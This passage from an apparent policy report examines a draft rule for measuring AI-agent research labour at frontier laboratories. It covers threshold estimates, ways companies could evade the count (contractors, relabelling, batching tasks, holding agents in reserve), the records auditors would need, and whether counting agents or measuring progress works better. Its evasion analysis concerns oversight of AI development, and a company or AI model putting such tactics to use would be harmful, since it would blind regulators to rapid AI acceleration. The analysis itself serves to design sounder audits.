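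If the laboratory's research is progressing at 1.3 times the earlier pace, it must send a notice but can keep expanding. At 1.6 times, it would have to stop expanding until it had assessed the risks. The table shows what the laboratory would report if the agency had written some clauses differently.

| Version of the rule | Best estimate | Range | Compared with 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As drafted | 6,600 | 5,200 to 7,900 | Above |
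| Three attempts per task, each counted | 19,700 | 15,600 to 23,800 | Above |
| Leaves out the 27% of work that nobody would have commissioned | 4,800 | 3,800 to 5,800 | Unclear |
| Leaves out contractors, who do a third of the work | 4,400 | 3,500 to 5,300 | Unclear |
| Uses the best engineer, who is twice as fast, as the reference | 3,300 | 2,600 to 4,000 | Below |

The laboratory does the same research in every row, but changing either the reference human or the treatment of extra work can move it across the threshold. The draft counts work that nobody would have commissioned, which inflates the figure, because excluding it would mean relying on what employees say they would otherwise have done. An agency could ask for both totals, but it would have to decide in advance which one has legal effect.

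### Ways to get around the rule

A company that wants a lower figure could move research to contractors. California's law covers revenue from *affiliates*, which it defines by control, and an independent contractor might not qualify as one. Clause 3 therefore depends on who the work is for, whoever owns the computers. Auditors could check the company's payments for contractors it left out.

Relabelling is harder to prevent because the line between research and product work is unclear. An agent that makes a model run faster may be serving customers, research or both. If the laboratory reclassified 40% of its tasks as product work, its figure would fall to about 3,900, with a range entirely below 5,000. Auditors would have to sample from all of the laboratory's internal agent work, including tasks it does not call research. If 5% of the tasks labelled as product work were really research, a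 random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one research task.

A company could evade a rule that counted agents on a fixed date by pausing them for that day. Under the draft, every day falls within a 28-day period, so pausing agents would lower the total only by reducing the research done. A company might instead delay reviewing results until after it reports. Assigning each result to the day the agent finished it, and estimating the accepted share from a sample, would remove the benefit of delaying.

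A company could also lower its count by combining small tasks into large ones, because Claude's time estimates are too high for short tasks and too low for long ones. With the errors in the previous section's illustration, sixteen one-hour tasks would count as 32 hours, but the same work recorded as a single task would count as eight. The sample in clause 6 therefore has to include tasks of every length, with a separate correction for each range of lengths.

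A company could also avoid clause 9 by running a very small sample, so that its range always extended below 5,000. The minimum sample size is meant to prevent this. The company could also assign its fastest engineers to the timed tasks, which would make the AI's work look smaller, so the auditor should choose the engineers at random.

Companies could have reasons to overstate or understate their figures, so auditors need to check for errors in both directions. Toner and colleagues note that companies may share information selectively to attract investment, and a large AI workforce could impress investors. Chan and colleagues expect that some might understate automation for fear of government intervention.

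### Honest errors, false alarms and missed alarms

Most errors would probably be accidental. If an agent crashes and its replacement gets a new identifier, the log may show two tasks instead of one. If this happened to 5% of tasks, the laboratory's figure would be about 5% too high, well within its range. Companies may also classify the same task differently, which Chan and colleagues consider an obstacle to comparing them. California and New York exempt reasonable, good-faith statements from their bans on misleading claims. A workforce rule could do the same and require a correction instead of a fine.

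One-off projects would cause false alarms. A company that normally has 4,000 full-time equivalents of AI research labour might spend a week rewriting old code at three times its usual rate, which would raise its 28-day average to 6,000. Under the draft, this leads to a notice and some questions from the agency, but the agency cannot stop the company from expanding unless progress has also sped up.

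Missed alarms are more serious. Hours of accepted work barely change when agents get better at choosing experiments or take over the last activity people still did. The pace measure in clause 8 would eventually detect both changes, but perhaps only after months.

A company could also hold a large workforce in reserve. In the AI 2027 forecast for late 2027, the company uses 6% of its computing to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. If it moved half of the experiment chips to running researchers, it could run almost four times as many. A company at 2,000 full-time equivalents could therefore reach nearly 8,000 within days, if it had enough useful work for the extra agents. The definition of a superhuman coder avoids this problem because it depends on what a company could run. An extra clause could similarly cover the labour that the company could supply within 30 days by reassigning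 its chips.

Auditing takes time, even when the alarm is correct. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. If an audit took four weeks, it would finish about eight weeks after the workforce actually crossed the threshold, because the average would take two weeks to catch up and the notice would take another two. A workforce that doubled every three months would by then be about 1.5 times the threshold.

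### What an auditor would need

An auditor would need three kinds of records to check the figure.

- Job logs show which tasks the agents performed. They should link every request to the subagents, repeated attempts and results that came from it, and software should write them automatically to storage that employees cannot edit.
- Computing records show whether the job logs are complete. They include an inventory of chips, the jobs that each group of chips ran, and bills from outside data centres.
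- Finished tasks show whether the work was real. The auditor would draw a random sample from the full log, have reviewers judge the results, and compare the time estimates with those of people who did similar tasks without AI.

Comparing the computing records with the job logs is the best protection against uncounted work. At one to five agents per chip, the range implied by Epoch AI's estimates, the laboratory's 1,000 working agents need 200 to 1,000 chips. If a company had 100,000 chips, an auditor who accepted records that left 1% of them unexplained could miss the whole workforce, or 6,600 full-time equivalents of research. To prevent this, the company's records would have to be much more precise than they are likely to be at first.

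Chan and colleagues think companies probably already track their computing closely, to manage costs and plan for new hardware, so the remaining task is to classify it. They suggest using one program to tag jobs on the computing cluster and another to tag conversations with internal agents. An auditor would have to test these programs too, since a classification mistake could hide a whole category of research.

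The laboratory would need only about three people to time 50 tasks and review 300 results a month. Giving outsiders access to its logs would be a greater burden, because they contain the company's research plans. Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of computing as highly sensitive and suggest reporting it confidentially, possibly as a total for the whole industry. An industry total would protect companies' secrets, but it could not show which of them had crossed a threshold.

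US developers may soon have auditors anyway. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, which handles policy on superintelligence, gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Under the bill that Mehr News Agency reports, companies could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The safety auditors could also check workforce figures if their contracts gave them access to job logs and computing records as well as models.

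A strict rule could reduce what governments learn in other ways. Some people with government experience told Toner and colleagues' workshop that AI companies share information willingly in informal conversations. Legal requirements could give companies' lawyers more say over what they share. An agency could run a voluntary trial of the draft before attaching any restriction to the number. The trial would also show how wide the ranges are.

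### The case for counting instances

The draft needs time estimates, reviewers, calibration samples and an agency with technical staff, while a count of agents needs little more than a log and would leave little to dispute once the unit was defined. An inspector could choose ten random moments in a month, ask how many requests the company's agents had in progress at each, and check the answers against the computing records within a day.

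Crude measures are common in AI regulation. California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to decide which models their laws cover, although training compute is an imperfect guide to how dangerous a model is. A rough measure is acceptable when it only determines who has to provide more information, because a mistake then leads to some extra paperwork.

Reorganising the example laboratory moved its count between 200 and 4,000 without changing its output, so a doubling of the count would mean little. But no such reorganisation could explain a thousandfold increase in a company's count. Officials could therefore rely on a count if they only want to know whether a company has dozens of agents or hundreds of thousands.

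These arguments support using a count as a first filter. An agency could require the full calculation only from companies that averaged more than 100 requests in progress over a week. The laboratory has about 1,000, so it could fall below this level without cutting its research only if its agents became ten times faster or more efficient. A legal limit on the count would still be easy to evade and would penalise companies for using slower agents. The amount of computing used by internal agents would be just as easy to apply as a filter and harder to change by rearranging the work.

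### The case for measuring only progress

Governments are interested in AI workforces mainly because these workforces might speed up AI progress. If officials can measure the acceleration, they may not need to estimate its causes. The pace of progress does not depend on how anyone defines a task, a reference human or an accepted result. It also reflects better research judgment, which the draft's measure of labour misses. Anthropic used the expected pace of progress to decide that it had crossed its own threshold in November 2026, without having to convert its 30,000 agents into researcher-equivalents.

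METR's plausible range for the speed-up at Anthropic, 1.3 to 3 times, is too wide to show whether a company has crossed a limit of 2 times. Chan and colleagues warn that many measures of automation show what has already happened, so there may be less time left to intervene once they look worrying.

The disagreement is about how quickly more AI labour leads to progress. If it produced better models within a few weeks, a workforce figure would give almost no extra warning, and auditors' time would be better spent measuring progress. If each new generation of models took six months to train and test, the workforce could grow several times over before any benchmark showed the effect. An agency could estimate the delay by measuring both labour and progress at the same company every month for a year or two. Until then, a rule based on progress alone would probably be simpler to defend in court,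 but a rule that also measured labour would be more likely to give officials time to act.
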